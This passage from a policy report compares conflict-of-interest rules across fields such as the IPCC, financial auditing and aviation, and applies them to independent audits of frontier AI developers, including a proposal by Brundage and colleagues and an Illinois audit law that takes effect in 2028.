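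The IPCC also distinguishes conflicts of interest from strong opinions. An expert who has argued for years that nuclear power is essential does not have a conflict for that reason alone. The panel deals with such views by choosing authors who disagree with one another. This is a good approach for AI, because almost every expert has a public opinion about how dangerous the technology is, and excluding them all would leave few people who know the subject.

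Governments agreed on these rules, and the IPCC and its parent bodies apply them. The IPCC keeps the declarations confidential, as the UN's AI panel does, so outsiders can't check whether it applies the rules consistently. But the IPCC's procedure for deciding what to do about a conflict is public.

### What AI auditors could borrow

Brundage and colleagues propose a system of audits for frontier AI companies that draws on finance, aviation and product safety. The paper has 48 authors, including staff of AVERI, METR, Apollo, Transluce and the AI Underwriting Company, all of which could gain work or influence if audits became standard. This is a reason to check whether the proposals favour existing evaluators, but several would make things harder for them.

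One proposal is to stop an auditor from depending heavily on a single client. In other fields, the usual warning level is 10 or 15 percent of the firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI may need a higher limit because there are few frontier companies. If an evaluator had four such clients that paid equal fees, a 15 percent limit would require it to earn at least 40 percent of its fees elsewhere, and a 10 percent limit would require at least 60 percent. FAR.AI's existing cap is much stricter because it covers all developers together.

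Financial auditors generally can't own shares in their clients. For AI audits, Brundage and colleagues would apply this ban only to the lead auditor and let other team members keep their shares if they disclose them. They worry that a complete ban would exclude too many experts, because former employees of private companies often can't sell their shares at short notice. This is less of a problem for Anthropic since its stock market listing. It would make more sense to limit the exception to people who can't yet sell than to include anyone who prefers not to.

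They make a similar compromise on waiting periods. Someone who recently left an AI company could do a narrow technical job on an audit but not lead it. The nominal leader could then sign conclusions that the former employee had written. Brundage and colleagues recognize this risk and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing. A short public note on who did what would also help.

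Their strongest proposal is an AI equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The new nonprofit would set standards, accredit auditors and punish or exclude those who did poor work. Governments would approve its standards, and people from outside the AI and auditing industries would hold a significant share of its board seats. It could check an audit by having another auditor repeat the work with the same access. The Gujarat experiment relied on similar checks.

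Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry levy as alternatives to having the audited company pay for its audit, but recommend none of them because the evidence is thin. They wanted to see progress on this by the end of 2026. Anthropic still pays under its later deal with Accenture.

They consider insurers promising because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. This incentive works well for ordinary accidents but less well for catastrophes, because insurance policies limit payouts. If an insurer's maximum payout is $1 billion, a $100 billion disaster costs it no more than a $1 billion one, so it would have little financial reason to pay for tests that distinguish between the two.

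Aviation shows the risk of letting a company's own staff check its work. The US aviation regulator gradually allowed Boeing to certify more of its own work, until Boeing was certifying 96 percent of the parts for its 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29 percent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Embedded evaluators are better placed because another organization pays them, but the hope of a job at the AI company could put similar pressure on them.

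### What Illinois will require

The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York require safety disclosures but no audit. The Illinois law applies to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million, and the audits begin in 2028.

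The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains these rules on the auditor's independence:

- The developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results.
- The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes.
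- The audit report must name everyone involved, list their conflicts of interest and explain how the auditor manages them.
- The lead auditor must sign the report.

The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so some cases are difficult. If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, it clearly can't hire Goodfire as its auditor, although OpenAI apparently could. The ban seems to cover the auditing organization rather than its staff, so an employee with shares in the developer might only have to be listed in the report. METR could probably qualify even if its donors owned billions of dollars in the developer's stock. It is also unclear whether free tokens for general use would count as a financial interest.

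The audit covers less than the public may assume. An auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's main safety section, which requires, among other things, that the developer follow its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover certain subjects, but the developer largely decides how much risk to accept, so a company could pass by carefully following a weak plan.

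Financial auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI. The AEF-1 standard could fill part of that gap, though evaluators wrote it for themselves and nobody inspects whether they follow it.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but must describe and justify what it removed as far as it safely can. State officials are also entitled only to a redacted copy, although another clause of the Act allows for the possibility that they may sometimes hold the full report. If a developer removed the most worrying evidence, the state might struggle to find out whether the removal was justified.

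Only the attorney general can sue under these provisions. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest companies the law covers and trivial for the largest. The penalties apply only to developers, so a careless auditor would risk its reputation but not a fine under the Act.

The Illinois Act omits most of the auditor-independence rules that Congress added after Enron. It doesn't ban auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit, require rotation, or impose a waiting period before an auditor can take a job with a client. Nobody routinely inspects the auditors, and the developer's managers can choose them without involving independent directors. An evaluator could audit a company every year while selling it monitoring software, as long as neither had a financial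 interest in the other and the audit fee didn't depend on the findings.

Illinois could add an inspector fairly easily. Large developers must already share the cost of administering the Act, so the legislature could charge them for inspections the same way. A federal law could replace the Illinois audit, but only if the state designated the law's requirements as substantially equivalent or stricter.

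In the table, "binding" means a law, treaty or intergovernmental body imposes the rule, and "voluntary" means organizations adopt it themselves. The last column shows who outside the organization checks compliance.

| Field | Disclosing ties | Limiting money or shares | Keeping people with conflicts out | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Voluntary journal form; binding US payment register | Voluntary, as at Cochrane | Voluntary, as at Cochrane | US government, for company payments |
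| Tobacco control | Binding duty on governments, with advice to make contacts public | Voluntary journal bans; advice to governments | Advice to governments | No official inspector; campaign groups publish rankings |
| US financial auditing | Binding | Binding, but the client still pays | Binding | PCAOB and SEC |
| Nuclear policy think tanks | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | None |
| General US think tanks | Voluntary; binding for House witnesses | Voluntary | Voluntary | House committees, for witnesses only |
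| UN climate panel | Binding but confidential | No fixed limit | Binding, with exceptions | None independent of the panel and its parent bodies |
| AI evaluators today | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | None |
| Illinois AI audits from 2028 | Binding | Binding, but the client still pays | No rule | Attorney general, without routine inspections |
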